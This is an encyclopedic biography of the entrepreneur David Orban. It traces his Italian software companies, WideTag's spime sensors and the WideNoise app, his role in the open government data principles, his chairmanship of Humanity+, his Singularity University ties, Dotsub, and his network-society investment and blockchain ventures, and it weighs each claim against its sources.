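# David Orban: companies, Humanity+, Singularity University and views on AI

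## Education and first companies in Italy

David Orban is an entrepreneur, investor and public speaker who was born in Budapest in 1965 and spent the first part of his career in Italy. He is best known for his involvement in transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to extend human life and abilities beyond their present limits. He chaired Humanity+, a non-profit that promotes this view. He also taught at Singularity University, which Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis announced in 2009 and which is an education company rather than a conventional university. He argues that progress in artificial intelligence speeds up faster than an exponential curve, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals.

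Many details of Orban's early career come from biographies he supplied himself. Two of these, Science 2.0's *David Orban* and the profile in interviewer Nikola Danaylov's *David Orban* (2011), share whole sentences, so they count as one source. Claims with no other support are attributed here to Orban.

Both profiles and the later biography on his website, *Who is David?*, say Orban studied physics at the University of Milan and the University of Padua. None of the three mentions a degree or gives a year, so it is unclear whether he graduated. The Science 2.0 profile, written while he was chairman of Humanity+, says he and his family lived near Milan.

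### Questar and Startupbusiness

Questar, an Italian software publisher and distributor, seems to be the first company in Orban's biographies. Elioplus, an online directory of software vendors and resellers, lists Questar as dealing in software and security since 1993, when Orban was in his late twenties. The claim that he founded it comes from Orban himself. The biographies describe its business as electronic distribution for developers worldwide through "the channel", the trade's word for resellers who sell developers' software to the final customer.

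Startupbusiness has a better-documented history, but Orban's role in it is less clear. His biographies describe it as a social network for Italian start-ups that was spun off from Questar. The Science 2.0 profile calls him its founder, while Danaylov's profile calls him its co-founder. Wamda's *Emil Abirascid* names Abirascid, an Italian journalist who writes about innovation, as founder and chief executive. An early team list from Startupbusiness itself names Abirascid first, followed by six other people, but does not include Orban. The evidence therefore supports calling Orban a co-founder at most, perhaps in the sense that Questar started the project while Abirascid ran it.

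By its own account, Startupbusiness began in 2008 with support from the Milan Chamber of Commerce and became a separate company in 2010, two years before Italy passed its first law on start-ups. Neither Questar nor Orban appears in that account of its origins. The publishing group Digital360 bought all of Startupbusiness in 2015. It became independent again in July 2024 under a new publisher, Designtech, and describes itself as the first Italian newspaper devoted to start-ups and venture capital.

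### Vulcano and Second Life

By 2007 Orban had become an advocate of Second Life, an online 3D world where users move about as avatars and build the places and objects themselves. On 31 March that year he spoke about tourism at RitaliaCamp, an informal conference at the University of Milan-Bicocca. Part of his audience attended in person, while the rest listened live as avatars on Vulcano, an Italian community's island in Second Life.

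The transcript *Second Life e il turismo* (2007) is the fullest record of Orban's thinking in those years. Enthusiasts had already built a Venice and a Tuscany in Second Life. Orban considered this a mistake, because a popular copy of Venice would fill up and whoever had paid for it would face complaints from visitors. A single region of the virtual world could hold no more than fifty avatars at once, and spending more money did not raise the limit. Even IBM, one of the platform's largest sponsors, had gathered some 160 avatars only by building an amphitheatre where the corners of four islands met, so that the islands' servers shared the work. Orban expected better hardware to raise the limit to 100, 200 or 400, but he thought this would make no important difference, since a television broadcast reached ten million people in an evening.

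Orban proposed reversing the arrangement by having enthusiasts take the monuments to other communities. Second Life users can carry objects they have made, so an enthusiast could keep the Colosseum or Piazza San Marco "in the pocket" and bring it out on visits, as an ambassador for Italian art, design or cooking. Orban wanted the monuments to be free, because charging for them would slow their spread. He suggested that people might instead have to pass an exam to become certified guides, with the privilege of carrying the piazza as the incentive.

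Orban's case against the copies is concrete and hard to fault, but he never explained how a Colosseum pulled from a pocket would bring anyone to Rome, which leaves a gap in his proposal. He also told the audience that there is no difference between the idea and the object inside Second Life, a remark that points to what he did next.

### WideTag, OpenSpime and WideNoise

WideTag set out to do something similar with the Internet of Things, physical objects fitted with sensors and connected to the internet. Its investor deck lists three founders: Leandro Agrò, the chief executive; Roberto Ostinelli, the chief technology officer; and Orban, the chief evangelist, whose job was to present the technology in public. Orban also lectured on the Internet of Things in 2009.

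They took their central concept, the "spime", from the American science fiction writer Bruce Sterling. He described it in *When Blobjects Rule the Earth*, a 2004 speech to the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH. The word combines "space" and "time" and refers to an object that can be tracked through both over its whole life. According to Rhizome's *Bruce Sterling*, he later explained that he did not necessarily expect the word to stick, but needed a short noun to draw attention to the prospect of things that carry a unique identity and generate their own histories. *More on Shaping Things*, the Institute for the Future's notes on Sterling's book, emphasizes the information about an object's design, manufacture, shipping, use and disposal. Sterling treats the physical object as secondary, something that exists only "now and then", while the relationships recorded around it last throughout.

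In *OpenSpime*, the announcement of the venture, Orban used the word "spime" more narrowly than Sterling. His spimes register their location and the time, and they track "some parameter around them." Sterling's spime accumulates a record of itself, which would make it possible to recycle a product properly, whereas OpenSpime's accumulates a record of its surroundings, as a networked sensor does. The narrower version had the advantage that a small company could build it. Orban knew that he was taking liberties. Experientia's *David Orban on the spime innovations and its dilemmas* reproduces a summary in which he wrote that nobody could tell the company it had misread the original vision, but that an entrepreneur, unlike a novelist, has to show that the plan is doable and then carry it out.

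OpenSpime planned to supply hardware reference designs and the software to collect the devices' measurements. *OpenSpimes*, a blog post of 11 March 2008, describes the first design, a carbon dioxide sensor. It measured the concentration of the gas in the surrounding air in parts per million and sent the reading by Bluetooth to a mobile phone, or by another wireless link to a laptop. The phone forwarded the reading to OpenSpime's servers, which combined readings from many users and placed them on Google Maps almost as they arrived. People could then publish the data, compare it or combine it with other data. Orban's announcement included a concept video of the sensor.

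WideTag wrote its system in Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson engineers developed for telephone exchanges. An Erlang program runs as many small processes that share no memory and communicate by sending messages, so one can crash without bringing down the others. A server that receives short reports from thousands of scattered sensors, some of them faulty, has much the same problem as a telephone exchange.

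Orban presented OpenSpime in March 2008 at ETech, the publisher O'Reilly's emerging technology conference. *Links for 2008 03 24* (2008) quotes Sterling describing the team as a start-up from Turin working on "ubiquitous computation in the service of sustainability." The company was then also called OpenSpime. Orban's biographies call it WideTag and describe it, in the words of the earlier announcement, as the provider of infrastructure for an open Internet of Things. The infrastructure kept the name OpenSpime.

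WideNoise, the product that reached the public, needed no new hardware. It was an iPhone application, on sale by January 2009, that measured noise with the phone's own microphone. The blog post *The world of mobile sensors* (2009) discussed it alongside a Nokia white paper, which argued that mobile phones, with subscriptions passing four billion, were already the most widespread sensing instrument in the world. According to the App Store description, reposted in iphone4.tw's *WideNoise 1.0*, the application cost $1.99, and its developers calibrated the microphone with a sound meter and pink noise, a test signal with equal energy in every octave. They then had to correct for the way manufacturers tune phone microphones to pick out a voice and suppress the background noise that WideNoise was meant to measure. The application sent each reading to the OpenSpime servers and displayed it on a world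 map, where users could see whether the neighbourhood was a "sleeping cat area" or closer to a rock concert. The description warned buyers not to rely on the application where they needed high accuracy.

Russell Davies (2009) tried the application that February and liked it less for measuring noise than for giving him something to poke at now and then while walking. He thought a scoring system would have made it perfect. He noted that the readings were only approximate, but still saw the application as "a sign of something important", that cheap sensors and a great many people could together measure things that mattered.

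EveryAware, a research project with funding from the European Commission, gave that idea a proper trial. It took over WideNoise, extended it and released it free for iPhone and Android. *Awareness and Learning in Participatory Noise Sensing* (Becker, Caminiti and colleagues, 2013) credits WideTag with the original application and describes what the project added. While the phone was recording, users guessed the noise level on a sliding scale, then saw their guess beside the measured value. They could also rate the place on four scales, such as love to hate and calm to hectic, and add their own tags. The team recruited users at a conference in London, around Heathrow airport and at a bookshop in Rome.

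Between December 2011 and June 2013 the project collected 41,478 measurements from 13,962 devices, or about three per device. A quarter of them came from Asia, where the researchers had done no recruiting. Together the readings covered less than five square kilometres, even counting every 15-metre square with at least one reading as covered. An article in a German regional newspaper set off a burst of measuring across the country in April 2013, but activity fell steeply over the following days. These numbers are modest for a free application with public money and press coverage, which suggests that a small company charging $1.99 was far from producing a live noise map of the world.

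Becker and colleagues focused more on the users than on the map. People who had taken many measurements guessed the noise level more accurately than beginners, added more tags, and judged loud places more harshly and quiet ones more kindly. The researchers interpreted this as learning and growing awareness. That may well be right for the guesses, since each user received an immediate correction. The evidence is weaker for the tags and ratings. Only 43 users submitted fifty or more measurements, and the study compared their later ratings with everyone's first few. People who measure noise fifty times probably cared about it to begin with, and some of the Heathrow volunteers came from the mailing list of a campaign against the airport's expansion.

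WideTag became less prominent, though its website was still online when Becker and colleagues consulted it on 29 October 2013. By then, Orban had moved to New York to run the subtitling company Dotsub. Danaylov's profile already identified him as its chief executive in November 2011. *Who is David?* credits him with several companies over more than twenty years but does not mention WideTag, Questar or Startupbusiness.

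### Open government data

On 7 and 8 December 2007, three months before the OpenSpime presentation at ETech, Orban took part in a meeting of thirty open government advocates in Sebastopol, California, to define what it means for government data to be open. Its influence lasted longer than that of any of his Italian companies, except perhaps Startupbusiness. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Ten Principles For Opening Up Government Information*, Carl Malamud and Tim O'Reilly led the meeting, O'Reilly's company hosted it, and the foundation, an American transparency group, paid for it with a grant. Ethan Zuckerman wrote in *Towards the principles of open government data* (2007) that most of those present were activists, "data junkies" who knew what geeks and journalists needed from a government.

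Under the resulting text, *The 8 Principles of Open Government Data*, data should be complete, except for what privacy, security or legal privilege protects. It should be primary, meaning in the full detail in which officials collected it, not summarized, and it should come out quickly enough to keep its value. It should be accessible to the widest range of users and in a form that a computer can process, which rules out a scanned page of numbers. Nobody should have to register to get it. No single company should control the file format, and no copyright, patent or trade secret should restrict use of the data. The principles apply only to data that is already public and do not address which data a government ought to publish.

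The list of participants includes "David Orban (Metasocial Web)", alongside the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the programmer Aaron Swartz. Orban's blog post *Open Government Data Principles* describes the weekend in words that largely match the group's own request for comments, LessigWiki's *OpenGov/RFC*. Orban also filmed at the event and interviewed Lessig at its close. His biographies call him "a Founder" of the working group, which is accurate in the sense that all thirty participants were founders.

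A year later, Orban had a chance to raise the subject with Italian politicians. He announced on his blog in December 2008 that he would speak at the Italian Parliament the next day. The event was an open conversation among seven speakers, not an address to the sitting chamber, and was held before about a hundred people in the Sala delle Colonne, a hall of the Chamber of Deputies. The other speakers included Paolo Gentiloni, who became prime minister in 2016.

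The discussion was to start from Barack Obama's use of the internet in the American election the month before. Orban had two pieces of bad news from that day in mind. Household internet use in Italy had fallen from 43 to 42 per cent, the only decline among the thirty countries in a Eurostat survey, and the Italian prime minister wanted the G8 to discuss regulating the internet worldwide. Orban meant to tell the politicians that citizens could use the internet to take part in government, in addition to its uses in elections and in communication by parties and governments.

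## Humanity+ and Singularity University

Thirteen months after the event in Rome, Orban stood for election to the board of Humanity+. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had founded the organisation in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association, and by 2010 it had paying members and local chapters. In 2004 its libertarian and left-liberal members fought over its direction, and it afterwards leaned centre-left under its executive director, the sociologist James Hughes.

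### The election of January 2010

Orban joined as much of the old leadership was leaving. IEET (2010) announced on 8 January that Bostrom, Hughes, George Dvorsky and Mike Treder were stepping down after eight years, having served since the association's first board. All four belonged to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank on the social effects of new technology. Bostrom chaired it and Treder was its managing director (IEET, 2011).

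One reader commented under the announcement that this looked like a "divorce" between the two bodies, and hoped Humanity+ would now return to "radical and visionary futurism". Some ties remained, however. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Mike LaTorra both had ties to the institute and kept their seats on the board. Two of the candidates for the vacant seats also had ties to the institute.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2010 Humanity+ Board Elections* (2009) lists the rules. Six seats were open. Candidates nominated themselves, and only members who had paid their dues could stand or vote. Voting ran from 11 to 14 January, for a term from 18 January 2010 to 15 January 2012. The board met and voted entirely online, so Orban could take part while living near Milan.

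The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) contains statements from the ten people who stood. Natasha Vita-More had the strongest record in the movement. She was a designer and lecturer who had been president of the Extropy Institute, an older transhumanist group. Michael Vassar was president of the Singularity Institute, a research non-profit unconnected with Singularity University. He pointed to the institute's Singularity Summit of the previous October, which he called the largest transhumanist conference to date. Kristi Scott, an IEET intern, wanted to revive the student network. Joel Pitt, an ecologist from New Zealand who had worked on Goertzel's AI software, argued for himself partly by saying that he came across as normal. The other candidates were Jeff Jones, a physicist; Amy Li, a designer; Manas Roy, a philosophy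 lecturer in India; Victor Fersht, who offered to recruit in Russia and China; and Paul Grasshoff, who promised to help with routine work whether or not he won.

Orban's statement is short and reads like a manager's plan. He called Humanity+ "ready to dramatically enlarge its membership" and promised to propose ways to do this, make the organisation more visible and get it to state its goals clearly. He wanted it to take part in conversations on Twitter, YouTube and Facebook. He argued that because online activity is easy to count, the board could set measurable goals and check whether it met them, but he suggested no figures. He divided his time between Europe and the United States and meant to use this to improve coordination between the central organisation and its chapters. Vita-More and Vassar both wrote at length about ethics or reasoning, whereas Orban took no position on any particular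 technology or on the political quarrel that had occupied the association for years.

Orban and Scott both won seats. IEET described Scott that April as recently elected, but she resigned later in the year to concentrate on the institute. Pitt became the board's secretary, according to GigantiCo's *Howard Bloom for Humanity+ Board*, a member's blog post written during interim elections after the summer.

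### Orban's time as chairman

According to IEET's January notice, Goertzel was to chair the board in 2010, but Orban held the post by June. Either Goertzel served only briefly or the new board chose differently. Orban signed a preview of the June conference as chairman. He also introduced himself to the audience with that title on 12 June, according to *H+ Summit 2010 @ Harvard* (Orban, 2010), a transcript typed from the back of the room. The Lifeboat Foundation's advance notice, *Ray Kurzweil to keynote "H+ Summit @ Harvard"*, also lists him as chairman. It appeared while the organisers were still adding speakers, which suggests that he took over in the spring.

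The end of his term is harder to date. EU-Startups still called him chairman in March 2011, when it reported his appointment as chief executive of Dotsub. Goertzel's own biography from mid-2011, quoted in LittleSis' *Ben Goertzel has/had a position (Advisor) at Singularity*, lists him as vice chairman but does not name the chairman. Danaylov's profile of November 2011 describes Orban as a former chairman who was still on the board. That description may have been written later, because the sentence reads "He is the was Chairman", which looks like a correction to an older text, and the page was open to changes as late as 2024.

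Better evidence comes from his successor, Natasha Vita-More, whose curriculum vitae, *Natasha Vita More*, dates her time as chair from 2011 to 2018. IEET (2012) named her as chairman on 3 April 2012 and credited her and Goertzel with leading the organisation over "this past year". Orban therefore became chairman between late January and early June 2010 and left the post between March and December 2011, probably nearer March. He may have left because of his new job in New York, but no account of the handover confirms this.

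Vita-More led Humanity+ for longer than anyone else discussed here. After chairing it, she served as executive director until August 2024 and was succeeded by Edward Hudgens, according to Humanity+'s *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path*. A speakers' bureau biography lists Orban as an adviser to the organization.

### What Humanity+ did under him

The main event of Orban's chairmanship was the H+ Summit at Harvard on 12 and 13 June 2010. Its theme was "The Rise of the Citizen Scientist", and it followed a first summit in the Los Angeles area the previous December. Orban wrote in *What to expect at the H+ Summit* that he had spent an intense couple of months organising it with Alex Lightman, the executive director of Humanity+, and Kevin Jain, a Harvard student. Tickets cost about $300, with student discounts, and anyone could watch the live broadcast. More than fifty speakers were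 to cover subjects from robotics to longevity. Orban had kept the talks short for "maximum impact", except for keynotes by Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Stephen Wolfram.

He also changed how the audience asked questions. Everyone, even those in the hall, had to send them by Twitter, and Orban and Lightman would read them out. Orban explained that groups were watching in Moscow, St Petersburg and Melbourne, and that he wanted them to have the same chance to ask questions as the people in the room. This followed the programme he had set out in his candidacy statement.

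Fitting fifty speakers into two days did not work. The New Atlantis, whose reviewer attended both days, reported that the conference ran about twenty minutes late throughout and that the organisers skipped every question session. Most speakers had ten minutes, nearly all of them seemed rushed, and the citizen scientist theme ended up "barely a footnote". Someone the reviewer took to be Lightman kept calling out comments during the talks. The reviewer had no sympathy for transhumanism and would probably have disliked a better-run conference too, but the complaints about timing are factual. The reviewer also wrote warmly about the party on the first evening, where people who knew one another only online could finally talk in person.

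Jain told the reviewer that his student group, the Harvard College Future Society, had done much of the organising, so the reviewer remarked that it was strange for Humanity+ to put its name to the event. In his own account, Orban claimed a larger share of the work for Humanity+. GigantiCo, who watched the broadcast, thanked all three men and credited Jain with securing the venue.

The blogger GigantiCo thought the most important talk was by Robert Tercek, a television executive, who argued that transhumanism had a public relations problem. GigantiCo found most of the other talks familiar and described Kurzweil as "preaching to the choir". The blogger responded by nominating Howard Bloom for the board. Bloom was a science writer who had earlier run a publicity firm for musicians including Prince and Bob Marley. Orban was evidently not alone in thinking that Humanity+ needed a wider public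 more than new ideas.

At the summit, Lightman interrupted a talk to announce that Humanity+ had bought back *H+ Magazine*, which had begun in 2008. Humanity+ had sold it to the publisher Better Humans, which had recently put it up for sale again. The magazine had stopped appearing on 1 June. It relaunched on 20 July under the same editor, R. U. Sirius, with an interview with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and an article by Lightman on the BP oil spill, according to KurzweilAI's *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010).

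A second conference followed at Caltech on 4 and 5 December. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ @ Caltech Conference 12/4-5* (2010) gives a tighter programme, with four half-day sessions on the mind and media, longer healthy life, intelligence, and business. KurzweilAI's *Experts to 'redefine the future' at Humanity+ @ CalTech* (2010) does not list Orban among the speakers, and quotes Max More, the vice chair, speaking for the organisation. Humanity+ used the conference to launch a "Plus" membership, which gave 50% off tickets, compared with 10% for full members. This was the closest it came to the membership drive Orban had promised, but it is unknown whether it brought in many people.

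Orban promised closer ties with local groups, but Humanity+ ended all its affiliations with other organisations in April 2010 while it reconsidered its criteria, and took down its page of affiliates. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Affiliation Renewed with Humanity+* (2010), that group, an affiliate since 2006, regained its status in October, six months later. Affiliates were separate organisations, unlike the chapters Orban had written about, and he may not yet have been chairman in April, but ending the affiliations was still at odds with the leadership's aim of improving coordination.

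### Singularity University

Orban's connection with Singularity University began before he joined the Humanity+ board and seems to have outlasted his chairmanship by years. Kurzweil announced the university at a TED talk, and Diamandis became its first chairman. It began as a non-profit at the NASA research park in California, with a ten-week summer course, the Graduate Studies Program, for people who wanted to apply fast-moving technologies to global problems. Its early backers included Google, Nokia and Autodesk.

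In 2012 the founders began converting Singularity University into a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to some public good. The new company, Singularity Education Group, incorporated in 2013 and took over the name. It sells five-day executive courses and consultancy, runs an incubator for start-ups, and licenses its brand to partners abroad. It has never been accredited. In 2018 it raised $32 million from investors, and that same year some of its faculty complained that it was too focused on profit.

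In January 2010 Orban called himself "Advisor, and European Lead" at Singularity University. By March 2011 EU-Startups listed him only as an adviser, and Danaylov's profile that November listed him as an adviser and lecturer. He became an adviser when he was about 45 and the school was about a year old. According to the Science 2.0 profile, he received the post "in recognition of his lifetime contribution to exponentially advancing technologies".

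Orban was one of at least three people who led Humanity+ in those years and were also advisers to Singularity University. Vita-More named herself as an adviser in the same election, and Goertzel's biography claims the position too. Vita-More's curriculum vitae specifies that she advised the track on policy, law and ethics from 2010 to 2013, which suggests that advisers helped with particular subjects and had little to do with governing the school. "Faculty" means that a person taught or spoke on its programmes and does not imply a professorship, since the school awarded no degrees.

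It is unclear whether Orban still teaches at Singularity University. An undated biography on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, describes him as a current faculty member of Singularity University "at the NASA Research Park". The company moved its headquarters from there to Santa Clara in 2019, so the biography either predates the move or relies on outdated information.

Another undated biography lists Orban as president of the SingularityU Italy Summit, a conference under the Singularity University brand. That is a smaller role than running an Italian branch of the company. He also founded Axelera, an Italian non-profit that spreads knowledge of "exponential technologies" and the global challenges they might help with. Its purpose is close to Singularity University's original one.

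### Advisory roles and existential risk

Of the other bodies Orban has advised, the Lifeboat Foundation is the most directly concerned with existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The non-profit tries to encourage science while discouraging the misuse of technologies such as nanotechnology and AI. Its blog post *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network* (2010), which urges people to take well-paid jobs and give much of the money away, names the foundation, the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford as groups working to reduce these risks.

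Orban was on Lifeboat's scientific advisory board by January 2010. The appointment shows sympathy with the cause but is weak evidence of influence, because the board was large. It already had 200 members, in 23 sub-boards, when Howard Bloom joined, and it included Kurzweil and several Nobel laureates. Vita-More and Scott held similar positions. Lifeboat, in turn, was a media sponsor of the Harvard summit.

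Later biographies add the IEET and the Thiel Fellowship, neither of which appears in the 2011 profile. Orban is an adviser at the IEET, which connected him with the people whose departure had made room on the Humanity+ board. Existential risk was a large part of Bostrom's own work, but the institute also covered fairness and access to new technology. Orban is a mentor at the Thiel Fellowship, the investor Peter Thiel's programme of grants for young people who leave or skip university to build something of their own.

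## Dotsub, Network Society Ventures and later business roles

Orban was still chairman of Humanity+ when he became chief executive of Dotsub, a New York company that subtitled online video. Michael Smolens founded Dotsub in 2007, though Orban is sometimes credited with founding it. It was Smolens's ninth start-up, according to Slator's *Dotsub Ceases Operations* (2023). Smolens announced Orban's appointment on 16 March 2011 and stayed on as chairman. In the press release, reproduced in Startupbusiness' *dotSUB appoints David Orban as CEO* (2011), he called Orban "the perfect person to manage dotSUB's hyper-growth". EU-Startups used similar wording in its report but mistakenly described Dotsub as an Italian company.

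### Four years at Dotsub

Dotsub sold online tools for captioning, translating and indexing videos, and customers could use volunteers or professional translators, according to a biography from the speakers' bureau Grupo BCC. To subtitle a video for an international audience, someone first transcribes the speech and marks when each line should appear. Translators then put the lines into other languages and can keep the original timing.

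In the announcement, Orban gave the example of TED, which publishes its conference talks free online. He said that 6,000 volunteers had used Dotsub's platform to help TED publish more than 16,000 talks with subtitles in 88 languages. TED had only about 1,100 talks before 2012, according to *Amara* (Jansen, Alcala and Guzman, 2014), so the 16,000 must be a count of translations. On average, each talk had been translated into between 14 and 15 languages, and each volunteer had produced fewer than three translations. The project had grown quickly since 2009, when, by TED's count, it started with 300 translations by 200 volunteers.

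It is less clear how much of this Dotsub did. TED's history of the project credits TED with developing the translation system, and Jansen and colleagues call that system "home-grown". Two of them worked for Amara, a rival of Dotsub, so they had little reason to draw attention to Dotsub's role. Both versions could be true if TED built its system around Dotsub's software.

Dotsub lost its best advertisement in May 2012, fourteen months after Orban's appointment, when TED moved its translators to Amara. TED wanted a tool that volunteers could learn quickly and that could handle far more video. The number of volunteers then grew from about 7,000 to nearly 25,000 in two years. But TED had also begun translating talks from independent TEDx events, so the increase does not show that Amara's software was better.

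Grupo BCC's biography credits Orban with four years of "rapid growth" at Dotsub. It names Cisco, Boeing and Bank of America among the clients but gives no revenue or staff figures. According to a list of his roles from Champions Speakers, a British agency, he became an adviser to Dotsub in 2015, which fits a four-year term. The same list says he founded Dotwords in 2014, while he was still in charge of Dotsub. Dotwords is a translation company in Milan that serves businesses expanding abroad. Neither biography describes a link between the two companies, though their names suggest one.

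Dotsub closed in 2023. Smolens wrote on its website that it could not continue "due to its current liquidity situation", meaning it had run out of cash. Dave Bryant, who was chief executive by then, had talked to Slator only that May about new jobs in the language industry. The market for translating and subtitling media had grown by 11% in 2022, so weak demand was not the obvious cause. Orban had stepped down as chief executive about eight years before the closure, so it is poor evidence about his management.

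### The network society argument

By the time he left Dotsub, Orban was promoting the idea of a "network society", in which decentralised technologies take over functions of hierarchical states and companies. The sociologist Manuel Castells had already used the phrase for a more troubled condition. According to the summary in *Making sense of our connected world*, from the Berlin internet institute HIIG, Castells saw networks as abstract and unstable, and thought that people caught up in them look for meaning and autonomy in national, religious or sexual identities.

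Orban starts from the premise that technology sustains social change, because a society can organise itself only in ways its tools allow. *The Capital Of Capital* illustrated this with the history of money and record-keeping, from Mesopotamian clay tablets to double-entry bookkeeping, banknotes and global capital markets. In his account, each new system let societies coordinate on a larger scale.

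Orban argues that the current wave of technology favours small groups. In an interview with the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, *Quién es y cómo piensa David Orban, el inversor que trajo dólares*, he contrasted it with nuclear power, where building a reactor takes decisions worth billions of dollars and years of waiting for a return. Individuals and small groups can decide for themselves whether to try the technologies that interest him, and these spread from the bottom up. The newspaper defined such "exponential" technologies as those that double in power or processing speed every year while their cost halves. Orban's list includes robotics and digital manufacturing, which are unlikely to meet that definition.

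In *Announcing Network Society Ventures*, Orban (2016) concluded from this that decentralised networks "promise to be superior to traditional centralized and hierarchical organizations". He expected answers to the great global problems to come from tens of thousands of start-ups, not from "top-down control". His website biography calls the transformation "unstoppable".

The contrast with nuclear power is the most persuasive part of the argument, since a household can buy solar panels without waiting for a ministry. The conclusion follows less easily, because a cheap device that everyone carries can still depend on software that one company controls. And if technology only makes a form of organisation possible, people can still choose another, so the change is not unstoppable.

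Digital networks have also concentrated power, and this is the most serious difficulty for Orban. The media theorist Geert Lovink had once placed his hopes in networks, but in *Requiem for the Network*, Lovink (2020) declared an "age of network extinction". He argued that loose networks had suffered from vague aims and uncommitted members, and that platforms then displaced them. Schrape, in *Digital Technology and the Promise of Decentralization*, traces how the promise of decentralisation returned with each new technology, from the early web to Web 2.0, which was supposed to replace mass media with exchange between equals, and later to the Internet of Things and 3D printing. Orban had worked on the Internet of Things at WideTag. After so many disappointments, anyone who expects blockchains to decentralise society needs to explain why they will succeed where the web did not.

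Orban comes closest to an answer in remarks to a panel at Token Talks & Tastes 2.0, which he published on his website. He argued that voluntary exchange is "positive-sum", meaning that everyone who takes part gains, and that digital networks make such exchanges easier to coordinate. But people also join the big platforms voluntarily and benefit from them, and those platforms still become powerful. His argument supports trade in general but does not settle who controls the network.

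### The think tank, the consultancy and the fund

Orban has used the name "Network Society" for three organisations that do different work. He is the founder and a trustee of Network Society Research, a think tank in London. *Who is David?* describes it as present in more than 40 countries but doesn't explain what that presence involves. Champions Speakers dates the think tank to 2015, while Signal, an online directory of investors, lists him as a trustee from 2014. Orban also wrote an e-book on the subject, *Network Society*, which he offered through his consulting firm, Futuroid.

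Network Society Lab was a consultancy. Orban has since called it Network Society Labs and described it as a global network of blockchain consulting groups with offices in San Francisco, Buenos Aires, London, Malta and elsewhere. He writes about these offices in the past tense. El Cronista reported that the consultancy had six people working in Buenos Aires and an administrative and legal base in Uruguay.

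Network Society Ventures, founded in 2015, is a New York firm that invests in seed-stage start-ups. Orban announced it as his own decision, but the financial website Zonebourse lists Philippe van den Bossche and Scott Mize as his co-founders. Waveup's database entry, *Network Society Ventures*, names only Orban and van den Bossche. In 2016 the fund was still "in formation", and Orban expected it to start investing later that year in fields such as energy, food, health and finance.

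### What the fund invested in

The best-documented investment is in Sun Exchange, whose users buy solar panels and rent them out. The company records the panels on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept on many computers, and handles payments in cryptocurrency. CoinDesk's *Blockchain Startup Sun Exchange Raises $1.6 Million in New Seed Funding* (2017) lists Network Society Ventures among the backers, with Kalon Venture Partners and the start-up accelerators BoostVC, Techstars and Powerhouse. The article does not break down the $1.6 million by investor, so Orban's share is unknown.

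Sun Exchange fits his theory well because it lets many small owners do what a power company would otherwise do. It later raised more money. Briter's *The Sun Exchange* lists $8.6 million over eight deals, including $2.5 million in September 2021. Later investors were interested, but these figures don't establish whether the early ones made a profit.

Waveup names two more portfolio companies, FREDsense (environmental monitoring) and Capitainer (diagnostic equipment), but no other source confirms either. Signal lists only one investment by Orban and gives his usual range as $50,000 to $500,000, with $100,000 preferred. According to the investor database Altss, Network Society Ventures names no portfolio companies on its website and does not publish its performance. The size of the fund is not public either.

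Orban told El Cronista that he planned to invest $1 million worldwide in amounts of $25,000 to $50,000, enough for twenty to forty projects. At most four would be in Argentina. These plans were small by venture capital standards. The interview is undated, but it describes him as three years into funding technology companies, which would place it around 2018 or 2019.

Such young companies sometimes had neither a working product nor financial accounts, so Orban said he looked at the size of the market, the inefficiency the technology would remove and the team's resilience. He was also wary of fashion, and cited a report that 40% of European start-ups claiming to use AI did not use it.

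The projects under consideration were not closely related to the global challenges in his announcement. One would sell seats on private jets for about the price of an airline ticket. Another would use a blockchain to certify photographs, video and sound recordings for inspections. A third would sell investments in cattle as digital tokens, and a fourth would create tokens for sports fans. El Cronista does not report whether any of them received money.

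### Bitcoin and Ether

Accounts date Orban's first Bitcoin investment to either 2010 or 2011. His own biography gives 2010, when a coin cost less than a dollar. Even a small purchase would have become very valuable if he had kept it, but he has not said how much he bought or what he did with it.

He also claims to have been the first person to own Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, at its "launch in 2014". Ethereum's developers sold Ether in advance in the summer of 2014, but nobody could spend or transfer it until the network started running in July 2015. Orban presumably means that he was the first buyer in the advance sale. Buyers paid in Bitcoin, whose transactions are public, so he could support the claim by showing that the first payment was his. Champions Speakers and the profile site me.sh repeat the claim without adding evidence.

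*Who is David?* lists Orban as an adviser to and investor in several blockchain companies and funds, including Bancor, Neuromation, Swarm Fund, Blockchain Capital and Wealth Migrate, but does not distinguish those he invested in from those he only advised. The list also includes Bitnation, a project to provide government services on a blockchain and perhaps the most literal attempt at a network society. Outside cryptocurrency, he invested in a fund attached to Singularity University's start-up accelerator.

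### Posts since 2018

The Singularity Group (2018) announced on 8 August that Orban and Eric Sarasin had joined its board. The group is a Swiss investment company that manages assets and develops stock market indices, and it has no connection with Singularity University. Evelyne Pflugi and Tobias Reichmuth founded it in 2017. Champions Speakers lists Orban as an adviser to the company from 2020, so he may have left the board by then.

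In 2019, according to the same list, he became chairman of the Supervisory Council at SingularityNET, a third organisation with a similar name. Ben Goertzel, his former colleague on the Humanity+ board, founded SingularityNET to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, outside the control of any central power. *SingularityNET (AGIX) Releases Final Supervisory Council Progress Update* (Jengar, 2024) describes the work of a later council, elected in October 2023 for six months to draft a plan for decentralising SingularityNET itself. The council shifted from designing new governance rules to checking how decentralised the organisation already was. SingularityNET thanked the council but noted disagreements on several points. Jengar does not mention Orban, so he may have had no part in this. The episode is still relevant to his theory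 because SingularityNET was founded to decentralise AI and, seven years later, was still looking for a way to decentralise its own organisation.

Since July 2021, Orban has been managing adviser of Beyond Enterprizes, which advises blockchain projects on strategy and technology. In October 2023 he founded Actioneer, where he is chief executive. The company uses AI to coach start-up founders and aims to make advice cheaper than a human mentor's. It also offers a service for investors. Orban has taught as an adjunct professor at LUISS Business School in Rome, and his advisory posts include the Emma Group (2020), CheetahX (2022), Sensay (2024) and RaiseTalks.ai (2025).

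Lists of his current posts are unreliable. Signal marks dozens of positions as "Present", including chief executive of Dotsub, which closed in 2023. It also lists him as founder and chief executive of AISoftware, but Champions Speakers lists him as a product manager there in 1987.

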